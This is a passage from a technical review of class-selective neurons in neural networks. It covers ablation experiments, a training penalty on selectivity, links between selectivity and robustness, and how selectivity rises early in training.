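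Ranking neurons separately within each layer reversed the result. Removing neurons with low mutual information or low KL selectivity did less damage than random removal, and removing those with high values did more. The later journal version, *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, makes this claim only for networks with ReLU neurons. Amjad and colleagues had also trained networks with sigmoid neurons, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1.

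The journal version attributes the reversal to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend inside every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Four made-up neurons are enough to produce it:

| Neuron | Mutual information (bits) | Accuracy lost on removal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, neuron A | 0.1 | 5 |
| Layer 1, neuron B | 0.2 | 6 |
| Layer 2, neuron C | 0.5 | 1 |
| Layer 2, neuron D | 0.6 | 2 |

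Within each layer, removing the more informative neuron does more damage. Across all four neurons, however, the rank correlation between informativeness and damage is −0.6. The MNIST networks had the conditions for this reversal, because second-layer neurons were individually more informative than first-layer neurons but removing them did less damage. Removing the least informative neurons across the whole network mostly removed first-layer neurons, which supply the general features that the second layer combines.

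Both experiments removed progressively larger groups of neurons, so the reversal came from ranking neurons within layers, not from removing many at once. Amjad and colleagues removed groups because removing a single neuron often changes almost nothing.

Simpson's paradox can't fully explain why these results differ from those of Morcos and colleagues, who also checked each layer separately and did not find that more selective neurons mattered more. Ranadive and colleagues did find this when they removed progressively larger groups of neurons, but only in the last module of their ResNet-50. The experiments on fully connected and convolutional networks also used different measures, so it is hard to tell whether the network or the measure matters.

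Inactive neurons may also explain some of the within-layer result. A ReLU neuron that never switches on scores zero on all three measures, and removing it does no harm. Suppose half of a layer's neurons are inactive. Removing the lowest-ranked half then does no harm, while removing a random half takes out about half of the active neurons. Removal by rank would therefore do less damage than random removal even if selectivity made no difference among the active neurons. Amjad and colleagues suspect that many neurons in their CIFAR-10 networks were inactive or uninformative, so this explanation could apply there.

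The MNIST networks could lose up to 50 of the 100 neurons in their second layer with a negligible effect on accuracy. Beyond that, accuracy depended on the order of removal. Removing the neurons with the lowest KL selectivity first did the least damage, so the selective neurons that remained were nearly enough for classification. The most damage came from first removing the neurons with the highest mutual information, so those came closest to being necessary. Amjad and colleagues conclude that deeper layers do benefit from "cat neurons".

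They point out that ranking neurons by KL selectivity also has a weakness. If one class is especially easy to recognize, every highly ranked neuron in a layer may be selective for that class. Keeping only the top-ranked neurons could then leave a network that recognizes the digit 1 but confuses all the other digits.

### Shared information and joint information

Individually informative neurons in a deep layer must carry much of the same information. Identifying one of ten equally common classes takes 3.32 bits, so a layer can't carry more than that about the class. If each of 100 neurons carried 0.3 bits, the total would be 30 bits, and most of that would have to be repetition. Later layers can't add information about the class, so when single neurons become more informative with depth, we would expect more repetition among them. Amjad and colleagues give this as the reason their deeper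 layers withstood removals better.

Neurons can also carry information that none of them has alone. The journal version gives an example with two neurons and two classes, which here are cats and dogs:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Class |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | cat |
| off | on | dog |
| on | off | dog |
| on | on | cat |

If the four cases are equally common, each neuron is on for half of the cats and half of the dogs, so its selectivity index, mutual information and KL selectivity are all 0. Together the two neurons identify the class perfectly, but if either one is removed, the network's accuracy falls to chance. Any of these measures would rank both neurons last, so an experimenter who removed the least selective neurons first would cause this drop immediately.

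It is unclear how common this is in deep layers. *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance* measures redundant and joint information in groups of neurons and finds mostly redundancy in the first layer and mostly joint information in the last. Amjad and colleagues had inferred the opposite trend, partly from how many neurons a layer could lose. That is only indirect evidence of redundancy, because a layer might also tolerate removals if later layers don't use some of its neurons. If joint information dominates the last layer, no score computed for one neuron at a time can fully predict the effect of removing a group there.

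### Selective neurons that respond strongly

Hayne and colleagues took response size into account when choosing groups of neurons. They tested AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet101 and the compact MobileNetV2, all trained on ImageNet. They used 50 classes for AlexNet and eight for the other three.

For a target class, such as bookcases, they proceeded layer by layer:

1. Average each neuron's response to bookcases, and average its response to a random selection of other classes.
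2. Take the difference between the two averages as the neuron's selectivity for bookcases, and its average response to all the pictures as its size of response.
3. Divide the neurons into four equal strips by selectivity, then divide each strip into four equal cells by size of response.
4. Set all the neurons of one cell to zero, and record how far "bookcase" falls in the network's ranking of the thousand classes, averaged over the bookcase pictures.
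5. Restore the cell and repeat with each of the other 15.

In a fully connected layer of 4,096 neurons, each cell holds 256. The other cells in the layer serve as controls because they contain the same number of neurons.

Removing the cell highest in both selectivity and size of response did the most damage in all four networks, and in AlexNet and VGG16 few other cells mattered. Removing neighbouring cells did far less damage. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, removing the highest cell lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on average. For the junco, a small bird, no removal in any layer lowered the rank by more than 60 places, and the most damaging removal was in the last hidden layer.

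These figures don't show that recognizing bookcases depends on selective neurons five times as much as recognizing juncos does. A network gives the wrong answer as soon as the right one drops from first place to second, so an average fall of 60 places could mean that it misclassifies nearly every picture. The average can also hide large differences between pictures. An average fall of 300 might mean that the right answer fell 300 places for every picture, or that it fell 900 places for a third of them and not at all for the rest.

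The score also covers only pictures of the target class. It shows that the network got worse at recognizing bookcases, but its accuracy on other classes may have fallen just as much, for instance because the cell included neurons that respond to any indoor scene.

This fits Hayne and colleagues' view that earlier correlations were weak because they left out response size. However, their "selectivity" is a difference between average responses, while the selectivity index is a ratio. A neuron that averages 5 on bookcases and 4 on other pictures has a difference of 1, as does a neuron that averages 1 on bookcases and 0 on other pictures, but their indices are 0.11 and 1.00. On the grid, the two neurons have the same selectivity, and the one with the lower index has the larger response. The most damaging cell may therefore contain many neurons that are unselective by the index.

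Some of the damage may come from removing the large constant part of strong responses. If that explained all of the damage, removing strongly responding neurons should have been harmful whether or not they favoured the target class. In AlexNet and VGG16, removing the ones that didn't favour it mostly wasn't harmful, so selectivity for the class explains some of the damage. In MobileNetV2, strongly responding neurons mattered more generally, so it is harder to rule out the constant part as the full explanation.

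### Information that is present but makes no difference

Hayne and colleagues also tested each cell with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the class from a weighted sum of neurons' responses. Researchers often use probes to locate information in a network, assuming that the network relies on the same neurons from which a probe can read the class.

The probes worked best on the cells most selective for the target class and those most selective against it, whose neurons respond less to bookcases than to other things. A neuron that responds less to bookcases is as useful to the probe as one that responds more, because the probe can give it a negative weight. Yet removing the cells selective against a class had no effect on the network's ability to recognize it, and only some of the cells selective for the class reduced that ability when removed.

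Part of this result is unsurprising because Hayne and colleagues measured the damage to a class only on pictures of that class. If a neuron already outputs close to zero for bookcases, setting it to zero changes almost nothing on bookcase pictures. But the neuron might normally lower the network's bookcase score for pictures of wardrobes and shop shelves. Removing it would then make the network mistake wardrobes for bookcases, which would show up only in the results for wardrobe pictures.

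Redundancy is a second reason for caution. Probes succeeded on many separate cells, so the network could still have used the others after losing one.

The mismatch shows that probes are not a substitute for removal. A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the neurons' activations can extract the information. But the probe's weights are trained for the probe's task, and the network's next layer has its own weights, which may give those neurons little influence or use them for something else. Hayne and colleagues suggest that probes have still been useful because the neurons they pick out partly overlap with the ones that matter. Probes are a reasonable way to find candidate neurons, which an experimenter should then test by removing them.

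### A category is not a single class

The groups whose removal has the largest effects are selective for broad categories, such as faces, which are not the same as very large classes.

A category can cover many labels, so damage to it is easier to detect than damage to a single label. Removing a neuron that responds only to Labradors can lower overall accuracy on ImageNet by at most 0.1 percentage points, but removing a group of neurons that respond only to dogs could lower it by up to 12 points, because ImageNet has about 120 dog breeds. The group's removal could be easier to detect even if each neuron in it contributes no more than the Labrador neuron.

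Networks can develop neurons selective for categories that were never labeled in their training. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes research in which networks trained to recognize objects developed neurons selective for the number of items in a picture. Other researchers found number-selective and face-selective neurons in untrained networks with random weights. An untrained network can't recognize anything, so those neurons weren't helping it to do so. Finding face-selective neurons in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network uses them.

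Removing a group of neurons can damage a network's ability to recognize a category or its ability to tell members of that category apart, so the result depends on which ability the experimenter tests. A network might lose its ability to distinguish a face from a teapot but, given only faces, still have enough information to tell one person from another.

There is some reason to expect a network to develop separate neurons for faces. *A tale of two lexica* describes how Dobs and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, one to categorize faces and one to categorize objects. Each did worse on the other's task than the network trained for it. The best features for faces are evidently not the best for objects, so a network that handles both might do better with separate sets of neurons. But neither network was trained on both tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how removing particular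 neurons would affect one that was.

Selectivity for features simpler than a class can also matter. Amjad and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing neurons selective for edge orientation from shallow layers lowered accuracy more than removing unselective neurons did. Removing them from deeper layers had little overall effect. An edge detector may respond almost equally to every class, so it would score low on class selectivity.

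### Suppressing face-selective neurons

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* provides one of the clearest group results. Its model, Topo-Omni, starts from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which takes images, sound and text as input. The researchers assigned every neuron a position on an imaginary sheet and trained the model further so that neighbouring neurons would respond alike. A 32-layer vision transformer processes the images.

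In one study, researchers found face-selective neurons by comparing responses to videos of faces with responses to videos of objects. They then suppressed the top 10% of these neurons in a vision transformer and tested it on classifying faces, bodies, scenes and objects. Its accuracy on faces fell to nearly zero, but it kept most of its accuracy on the other three categories.

As a control, suppressing the regions selective for bodies, scenes or objects instead lowered accuracy on faces only modestly. This control is more demanding than suppressing a random group, because it shows that losing a cluster of neurons with strong preferences doesn't abolish face recognition unless those neurons prefer faces.

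The researchers also pushed face-selective neurons towards the responses that faces typically produce. When they did this to 15% of these neurons, the model classified nearly every input as a face. Doing the same in the body, scene and object regions had similar but much weaker effects.

The individual neurons were weak face detectors. The face region analysed had 339 neurons and a selectivity ($d'$) of 0.36, meaning its responses to faces exceeded its responses to other things by about a third of a standard deviation. If responses follow a bell curve, a neuron with this value responds more to a randomly chosen face than to a randomly chosen non-face only about 60% of the time. Such a neuron would have failed a test for single-neuron face detectors, but many neurons with weak preferences can together produce a reliable signal.

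Topo-Omni's training rewarded neurons for responding like their neighbours, which may have concentrated face processing in fewer neurons than in an ordinary classifier. The researchers contrast its compact regions with the scattered selectivity typical of other networks, although they note that one can find and remove selective neurons in those too. The experiment shows that a vision transformer can depend on a face-selective group, but it is weaker evidence that one trained in the usual way does.

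### Neurons selective for a culture

Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, tested three models without this spatial training. Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, and the questions in this study covered foods, clothes, landmarks and the like from 25 cultural groups, defined mostly by country-language pairs. All the questions were in English, so that neurons selective for a language wouldn't be mistaken for neurons selective for a culture. They removed neurons only from the part of the model that produces the answer, not from the part that first processes the picture.

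They used about half of the questions to choose neurons and the other half to measure the damage. Their best method recorded how often each neuron was active for each culture and ranked it by the gap between its top culture and the runner-up. For each culture they removed 1% of the neurons. The controls were the neurons they had chosen for other cultures and a random 1%. Accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

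| Model | Removing the tested culture's neurons | Removing other cultures' neurons | Removing random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −5.52 | −0.64 | −0.19 |
| Pangea-7B | −4.33 | −0.72 | +1.02 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −1.39 | −0.63 | −0.50 |

Removing neurons for other cultures is a more informative comparison than removing random neurons. The culture-sensitive neurons clustered in particular layers, while the random neurons came from all layers, so a difference between their effects might reflect the layer. Neurons for other cultures came from the same ranking, so layer differences are a less likely explanation there.

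In two of the models, the damage was fairly specific. The evidence from LLaVA is weak. Removing a culture's own neurons changed 9.6% of LLaVA's answers to questions about that culture, and the test had about 5,200 questions. If each changed answer were as likely to be a gain as a loss, chance would typically move the average by around 0.4 points. The 0.76-point gap between the effects of removing a culture's own neurons and removing those of other cultures could therefore easily be noise, while Qwen's 4.88-point gap is unlikely to be.

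The results depended heavily on how the neurons were ranked. When Zhao and colleagues removed the neurons most often active for a culture, about 17% of Qwen's answers changed, both for that culture and for the others, and accuracy rose slightly. These neurons were active for every culture. Removing neurons ranked by the gap between the chosen culture and the runner-up changed 12.6% of the answers for the chosen culture and only 4.3% for the others. In Hayne and colleagues' grid, removal did the most damage when the neurons combined selectivity with a strong response, so here too high activity alone was not enough to identify the neurons that mattered most.

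Results from sound are also mixed. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) removed groups of neurons from an audio model. Removing 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech lowered accuracy on both emotions, but removing 26 shared by classical music and jazz improved accuracy on country and pop.

Even Qwen's loss of 5.5 points is much smaller than the collapse of face recognition in Topo-Omni. Zhao and colleagues removed a small share of the neurons, and the intact picture-processing layers may have supplied much of the information the model needed. A culture is also a much looser category than a face. A question about a sweet from Maharashtra and one about a temple in Tamil Nadu both count as Indian in the pooled groups, but they share little that a single set of neurons could detect.

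## Can a network be trained to do without class-selective neurons?

Networks can largely be trained to do without class-selective neurons, at least on small datasets. Leavitt and Morcos trained image classifiers with a penalty on class selectivity. These networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones, and in one case more accurate. Rewarding selectivity instead made networks less accurate.

To find out whether a network can learn without class-selective neurons, researchers have to discourage them from the start of training. Ablation can't answer this question because it only damages a network that has already learned to work with them.

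### A penalty on selectivity

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the usual classification loss, called cross-entropy. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term, called a selectivity regularizer:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the network's mean selectivity index, and the experimenter chooses $\alpha$. A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity in the loss, so training reduces selectivity. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary training.

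The training program computes the index of every hidden neuron on the current batch of pictures, averages the indices within each layer, and then averages across layers so that each layer has equal weight. Deeper layers have more neurons and would dominate a single average over all neurons. For example, a layer with 512 neurons would count eight times as much as one with 64.

Suppose that during training the cross-entropy is 1.90 and the mean index is 0.35. With $\alpha = -1$, the loss is 1.90 + 0.35 = 2.25. A weight change that lowers the mean index to 0.22 reduces the loss as long as it raises the cross-entropy by less than 0.13. With $\alpha = -20$, the same change reduces the loss as long as it raises the cross-entropy by less than 2.6. A weak penalty therefore removes selectivity only when doing so raises the cross-entropy slightly or not at all, while a strong one removes it almost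 regardless of the effect on accuracy.

### How accurate were the penalized networks?

Leavitt and Morcos trained an 18-layer ResNet (ResNet18) on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 of ImageNet's classes and images of only 64 × 64 pixels. They also trained a 20-layer ResNet (ResNet20) and a variant of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. For each value of $\alpha$, they trained 20 copies from different random starting weights.

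The third column below converts the mean index into a ratio. A neuron with an index of 0.35 responds about 2.1 times as strongly to its preferred class as it does on average to the other classes, since (1 + 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 2.1.

| Network | Mean selectivity index | Response to preferred class relative to others | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, no penalty | 0.35 | 2.1 times | 51.57% |
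| ResNet18, $\alpha = -1$ | 0.22 | 1.6 times | 53.60% |
| ResNet18, $\alpha = -3$ | 0.12 | 1.3 times | same as with no penalty |
| ResNet20, no penalty | 0.22 | 1.6 times | baseline |
| ResNet20, index cut by a factor of 2.5 | 0.09 | 1.2 times | no loss |
| ResNet20, index cut by a factor of 20 | 0.01 | 1.02 times | about 2 points lower |
| VGG-16, no penalty | 0.35 | 2.1 times | baseline |
| VGG-16, index cut by a factor of 5 | 0.07 | 1.15 times | 0.5 points lower |
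| VGG-16, index cut by a factor of 10 | 0.03 | 1.06 times | about 1 point lower |

For ResNet18, every penalty from −0.1 to −2.5 raised accuracy, the best by 2 percentage points. Accuracy fell below its level without a penalty only when the penalty was stronger than −3.5, by which point the mean index had dropped to 0.10. VGG-16 did slightly worse than the other two networks, losing a small but statistically significant amount of accuracy at the weakest penalty tested.

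The accuracy gain in ResNet18 is only limited evidence that selectivity itself does harm. Adding a term to the loss restricts which solutions training can reach, and many kinds of restriction improve accuracy on new images by discouraging memorization. A penalty on something other than selectivity might have produced as large a gain. The gain also appeared in only one of the three networks. The evidence that networks can do without most of their selectivity is much stronger, because it comes from all three and doesn't depend on why accuracy didn't fall.

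Changing selectivity could also slow training. An ordinary ResNet18 took 35 passes through the training pictures to reach 95% of its best accuracy. With $\alpha$ between −2 and 1, some networks took as many as 51. For ResNet20, training time did not clearly differ over a similar range of $\alpha$.

Leavitt and Morcos also penalized selectivity in only the first three layers or only the last three. In the first three, the penalty improved ResNet18's accuracy and made little or no difference to ResNet20's. In the last three, it lowered ResNet20's accuracy. It improved ResNet18's by less than half a point, and only over a narrow range of penalty strengths. Selectivity is apparently easier to do without in early layers, which fits the ablation results for the last module of ResNet-50.

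### Rewarding selectivity

Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even with the smallest reward tested (0.1). With $\alpha = 5$, ResNet18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%. At a strength of 2, networks trained with the penalty were 6 points more accurate than those trained with the reward.

Rewarding selectivity could harm a network for uninteresting reasons, and Leavitt and Morcos checked two of them. One was that the network might have done worse simply because it had fewer working neurons. Some of ResNet20's neurons had "died", meaning that they output zero for every picture and no longer learned. Leavitt and Morcos retrained the network with a variant of ReLU that lets a fraction of each negative value through. No neurons died, but rewarding selectivity still made the network do much worse.

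A neuron can also get a high index by responding weakly to a few pictures from one class and not at all to the rest. This didn't explain the losses in accuracy either. With $\alpha = 0.7$, most of ResNet20's neurons still responded to over 80% of the pictures, yet accuracy had already fallen by 5 points.

Another possible explanation is that the reward is the same whichever class a neuron favours. If every neuron in a layer responded only to frogs, the layer would have a perfect mean index, but the network could only tell frogs from everything else, not cats from lorries. Rewarding neurons for favouring *different* classes might do less damage. The experiment shows that raising the mean index is a bad way to train a network, but it doesn't show that selective neurons themselves harm the network.

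Meta AI suggests in its summary of the work that ordinary training produces as much selectivity as a network can have without losing accuracy. This describes ResNet20 reasonably well, because it lost no accuracy when selectivity was moderately reduced but lost some with any increase. It doesn't fit ResNet18, where ordinary training produced more selectivity than was best for accuracy.

### Did the selectivity just move?

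The penalty applies to single neurons, so training might satisfy it by spreading a selective signal over several of them. Suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs and has these two neurons:

| | Response to cats | Response to dogs | Selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 11 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Neuron 2 | 9 | 11 | 0.10 |
| Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 | 2 | −2 | |

Both neurons have a low index, but their difference separates the classes perfectly. If the next layer computes this difference and applies ReLU, the result is 2 for cats and 0 for dogs, which gives an index of 1. A network like this would still have all its selectivity, but in a direction (a weighted combination of neurons) instead of in individual neurons.

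Leavitt and Morcos used canonical correlation analysis to test whether the penalty had only moved selectivity into other directions in their two ResNets. The method compares two layers' responses to the same pictures by finding weighted combinations of neurons in one that match weighted combinations in the other. They turned the result into a distance, which is zero if rotating, stretching or shifting one layer's responses can reproduce the other's. If the penalty had only moved selectivity, a penalized and an ordinary network should have been no further apart than two networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

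They measured the distance between each of 20 penalized networks and each of 20 ordinary ones, 400 pairs in all, and compared these distances with those for the 190 possible pairs among the penalized networks. The mixed pairs were further apart at every penalty in ResNet20 and at every penalty except the weakest in ResNet18. The difference grew with the strength of the penalty.

So the penalty did more than rotate the responses. The test doesn't show what else changed, and some selectivity may have moved as well. The comparison is also slightly lopsided because the baseline contains only penalized networks. If ordinary networks vary more among themselves, mixed pairs would tend to be further apart for that reason alone.

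The other control measures selectivity directly. For each layer, Leavitt and Morcos used a computer search to find as many perpendicular directions as there were neurons, chosen to make the selectivity index as high as possible. The value along a direction is a weighted combination of the neurons' activations and can be negative, so they subtracted the lowest value along each direction before computing the index. They chose the directions using one set of pictures and measured selectivity on another.

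They call the result an upper bound on the selectivity that a linear combination could recover. The bound fell as the penalty got stronger, so the penalized networks had less selectivity on average across combinations of neurons as well as in single neurons. The bound is only an estimate, since a search can miss the most selective directions. Averaging over a full set of directions could also hide a few that remained highly selective.

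In the last two convolutional layers, however, the bound hardly changed with the strength of the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the penalty may have less effect so close to the output. A more basic reason is that a ResNet computes its Labrador score as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's responses, so the score is a direction in that layer. In any network that recognizes Labradors, the score must be higher for Labradors than for most other pictures, so no penalty can remove that direction without also removing the network's ability to recognize the breed. The penalized networks therefore still needed selective combinations of neurons near the output, even though they did without selective neurons.

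An even simpler way to lower the index is to add a constant to all of a neuron's responses. A neuron that responds at 2 to frogs and 0 to everything else has an index of 1. Adding 10 to each response lowers the index to 0.09, and the next layer could subtract the 10 with its bias. Leavitt and Morcos also measured precision, which depends only on how a neuron ranks the pictures, and adding a constant doesn't change the ranking. The penalty lowered precision too, so constants can't explain the whole effect.

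### Distorted and doctored pictures

A network with low class selectivity could be accurate on clean pictures but do worse on altered ones. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, tested this on pictures with ordinary corruptions, such as noise and changes in brightness or contrast, and on pictures with adversarial changes, which are small adjustments to the pixels, calculated from the network's weights to make it fail.

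Lower selectivity improved accuracy on corrupted images. Averaged over 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, ResNet18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was 13.5% without a penalty and 17% with $\alpha = -2$. The penalty improved accuracy on all 15 types in ResNet18 and on 14 of the 15 in a ResNet50. In ResNet20, it improved accuracy on 14 of the 19 types in a corrupted version of CIFAR-10.

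Some of ResNet18's improvement could reflect its higher accuracy on clean pictures. In an earlier workshop paper, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) divided each network's accuracy on corrupted pictures by its accuracy on clean ones. By this measure, the penalty still helped with 12 of the 15 corruption types in ResNet18 and 15 of the 19 in ResNet20. The benefit therefore seems real, although 17% accuracy is still low.

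Adversarial changes had the opposite effect. As the attacks got stronger, the less selective networks lost accuracy faster, and those trained with a reward for selectivity generally held up better. Very selective networks might have been hard to attack only because the attack's calculations worked badly on them, so Leavitt and Morcos also designed attacks on ordinary networks and tried the resulting pictures on the others. The more selective networks again did better against strong attacks, so faulty attack calculations explain at most part of the difference.

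A third test used 2,957 photographs from ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered images that classifiers tend to get wrong. Changing selectivity did not affect accuracy on these photographs.

Training networks to be more robust also changed their selectivity. AugMix, a technique that trains networks on mixtures of distorted pictures, lowered selectivity about as much as a penalty of −0.1 or −0.2. Training on adversarial pictures raised it, and stronger attacks raised it more. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selectivity and robustness each cause the other. They changed selectivity directly, so the claim that it affects robustness is well supported. The claim that robustness affects selectivity is less certain, because they changed the training pictures, which could have affected the two separately.

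Their proposed mechanism depends on how widely a network spreads its activity. In the early layers of less selective networks, responses varied along more independent directions, and small changes to the pixels had larger effects on the output. The neurons in these networks also reacted more consistently to such changes, which could give an attacker more neurons to exploit. Random corruptions also disturb many directions, but most of the disturbance may miss the directions that matter for the classification. This is plausible, though the measurements support the explanation for attacks better than the one for corruptions. Spreading a disturbance over more directions doesn't by itself explain why the disturbance should do less harm.

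### How much does "not necessary" cover?

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single neurons is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for these networks to perform well. Few people would have expected every highly selective network to be accurate, so the more interesting finding is that selectivity isn't strictly necessary. That finding is substantial, but it has several limits.

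Even the ordinary networks were not very selective. Their mean selectivity index was between 0.22 and 0.35, compared with about 0.85 in AlexNet's fully connected layers. The penalty typically suppressed neurons that responded about twice as strongly to their favourite class as to other classes, which is far from detecting a single class.

A few neurons can also be highly selective even when the mean is low. If 5% of neurons had an index of 1 and the rest had an index of 0.07, the mean would be 0.12, the level at which ResNet18 did as well as an ordinary network. A minority that small could matter, because Bau and colleagues found that 20 of a layer's 512 neurons, or 4%, carried most of what a network needed to recognize a class. The result for ResNet20 is harder to explain this way, because with a mean of 0.01, only about 1% of neurons could have an index of 1. ResNet20 can therefore do almost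 entirely without class-selective hidden neurons, losing just 2 points of accuracy.

The penalty acts on selectivity for labelled classes, but other properties of single neurons might matter more. Leavitt and Morcos point to work by Ukita (2018) on orientation selectivity, the tendency of a neuron to respond to edges at a particular angle. Ukita found that networks with more orientation selectivity did better on new pictures, and that ablating strongly orientation-selective neurons hurt accuracy more than ablating weakly selective ones. Ukita's results are compatible with Leavitt and Morcos's because an edge detector can have a class selectivity index near 0. But Ukita's evidence comes from correlation and ablation, so it doesn't show whether a network could learn to do without orientation-selective neurons.

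Invariance is another such property. A neuron is invariant if it responds to an object the same way when the object is turned or the lighting changes. *Three approaches to facilitate invariant neurons and generalization to out-of-distribution orientations* (2022) describes three changes to training that produced more invariant neurons and raised accuracy on unfamiliar orientations and lighting, in some cases by more than 20%. One enforced invariance directly in a hidden layer, much as Leavitt and Morcos enforced low selectivity. The other two, training for longer and adjusting batch normalization, could have raised accuracy for reasons other than invariance. Training single neurons for a particular property can evidently help a network, even though training them to be class-selective did not.

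Later writers have sometimes made a broader claim. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) presents the penalty experiments alongside evidence that self-supervision (training without human labels), dropout and batch normalization reduce selectivity but not performance. Dropout is a doubtful example, because it slightly lowered AlexNet's accuracy in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

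The datasets were also small, and Leavitt and Morcos call extending the penalty to many classes an open problem. This is difficult partly because computing the index requires an average response for each class in every training batch. Their Tiny ImageNet batches of 4,096 pictures contained about 20 per class. A batch of 256 pictures from ImageNet's thousand classes would contain only about 226 of the classes, most with a single picture. The index would then mostly measure selectivity for individual pictures.

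Ranadive and colleagues came closest to a replication at that scale, but not an independent one, since Leavitt and Morcos were among them. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet in batches of 256 and penalized selectivity in every module except the last. With $\alpha = -1$, the penalty made little difference to accuracy, which agrees with the results on small datasets. With $\alpha = -10$ or $-20$, networks penalized from the start of training did significantly worse than networks in which the penalty started a few epochs later.

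## Why do networks learn class-selective neurons?

Leavitt and Morcos end their paper on the selectivity penalty by asking why class selectivity emerges if it is unnecessary. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective neurons in the early and middle layers help a network during its first pass through the training images, then remain after they stop being useful. They have good evidence that selectivity peaks at the start of training. It is much less clear that the network needs this peak, because their main experiment could have given the same result if adding any strong term to the loss disrupts early training.

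### The early peak

Ranadive and colleagues trained ten ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 90 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images). After each epoch, they computed every neuron's selectivity index on 50,000 other images. Mean selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four modules, which are numbered 4 to 7. It fell over the next few epochs in modules 4, 5 and 6 and then gradually levelled off, but it stayed high in module 7, the last.

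They also saved a network every 1,000 batches during the first few epochs. Selectivity had already risen after 2,000 batches, about a fifth of the way through the first epoch and before the network had seen any image twice.

Results from two smaller networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, count against the idea that the remaining selectivity is a vestige of this peak. In both, selectivity rose early only in modules 6 and 7, but modules 4 and 5 still settled at an index of 0.2 to 0.3, about the same as in ResNet-50. If those modules can reach that level without a peak, the peak isn't needed to explain it.

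Leavitt and Morcos found that nearly every neuron in their networks changed its preferred class at least once during training. Some of those changes may have come in the first few batches, when preferences were mostly random. Still, a neuron that prefers Labradors at the end of training may have preferred another class during the peak.

Other kinds of selectivity develop differently. *IRIS* (2026) tracked selectivity for edge orientation during the training of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer. The early layers were the most orientation-selective and became so very early in training, while the deep layers gradually lost their selectivity.

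### Removing selective neurons at different epochs

Ranadive and colleagues tested whether the network uses its selective neurons more during the peak. At successive stages of training, they again removed neurons from each module, either in order of selectivity or at random. Accuracy is low early in training and can't fall far, so they rescaled it to run from 0 to 100 at every epoch.

In modules 4 and 6, removing the selective neurons first did more damage early in training than later. The effect was clearest in module 6 and hard to see in module 5. Random removal did about the same damage at every epoch, so networks don't seem to be more fragile in general early in training.

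But in the early and middle modules, removing random neurons did more damage than removing selective ones at every epoch, even during the peak. The selective neurons there were therefore always less important than typical ones, though the gap was smaller at the start of training. Module 7 was the only module where removing selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones, and this was true throughout training.

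The gap could also have grown because the highest-ranked neurons in the middle modules respond more and more weakly as training goes on. Removing them would then do less and less damage, even if the network's use of class selectivity hadn't changed.

### A nearly linear network

Ranadive and colleagues propose that early layers learn to favour classes because the network is close to linear early in training. In a linear network, each layer computes only weighted sums of the layer before, so a stack of layers can compute no more than a single layer can. For example, doubling a number in one layer and tripling it in the next is the same as multiplying it by six in one layer. ReLU normally prevents this equivalence by setting negative values to zero.

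A nearly linear network gains little from having early layers detect edges and later layers combine them into objects such as dogs. All the layers can learn crude class signals together, for instance that a mostly blue picture is more likely to show a shark than a Labrador. A ResNet's shortcuts can carry such a signal from an early layer to the last, where it contributes to the class scores. Later in training, when the network can compute more complicated features, the early layers are more useful for other tasks and become less class-selective.

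The evidence comes from centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two layers are. For each layer, CKA calculates how similar the responses to every pair of images are, then compares these similarities between the two layers. A value of 1 means that they match up to an overall scale. In six networks, module 4 was very similar to module 7 and to the output layer during the first few epochs, and much less similar afterwards. The other pairs of modules showed the same pattern.

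This is what we would expect if the proposal were right, but CKA doesn't measure linearity. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons that vary independently and by equal amounts, and the next layer multiplies one of them by 100 and copies the rest. That step is linear, but the CKA between the two layers is only about 0.1. CKA can also be high when the steps between layers are nonlinear. A ResNet's shortcuts copy responses forward, so early and late layers will have similar responses whenever the layers in between add little, however nonlinear those additions are.

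Similarity and selectivity fall at the same time, which suggests they may be linked, but many other things change then too. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) lists several, including the emergence of small subnetworks that can be trained on their own.

A more direct test compares the young network's answers with those of a linear classifier. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for:

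$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L)$$

Here $I(F;Y)$ is the information that the network's answer $F$ gives about the correct label $Y$, and $I(F;Y \mid L)$ is the information it adds when the linear classifier's answer $L$ is already known. One task was to tell CIFAR-10's first five classes from its last five. When the network first matched the linear classifier's accuracy, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the information in the network's answers. A random classifier of equal accuracy would have accounted for 31%.

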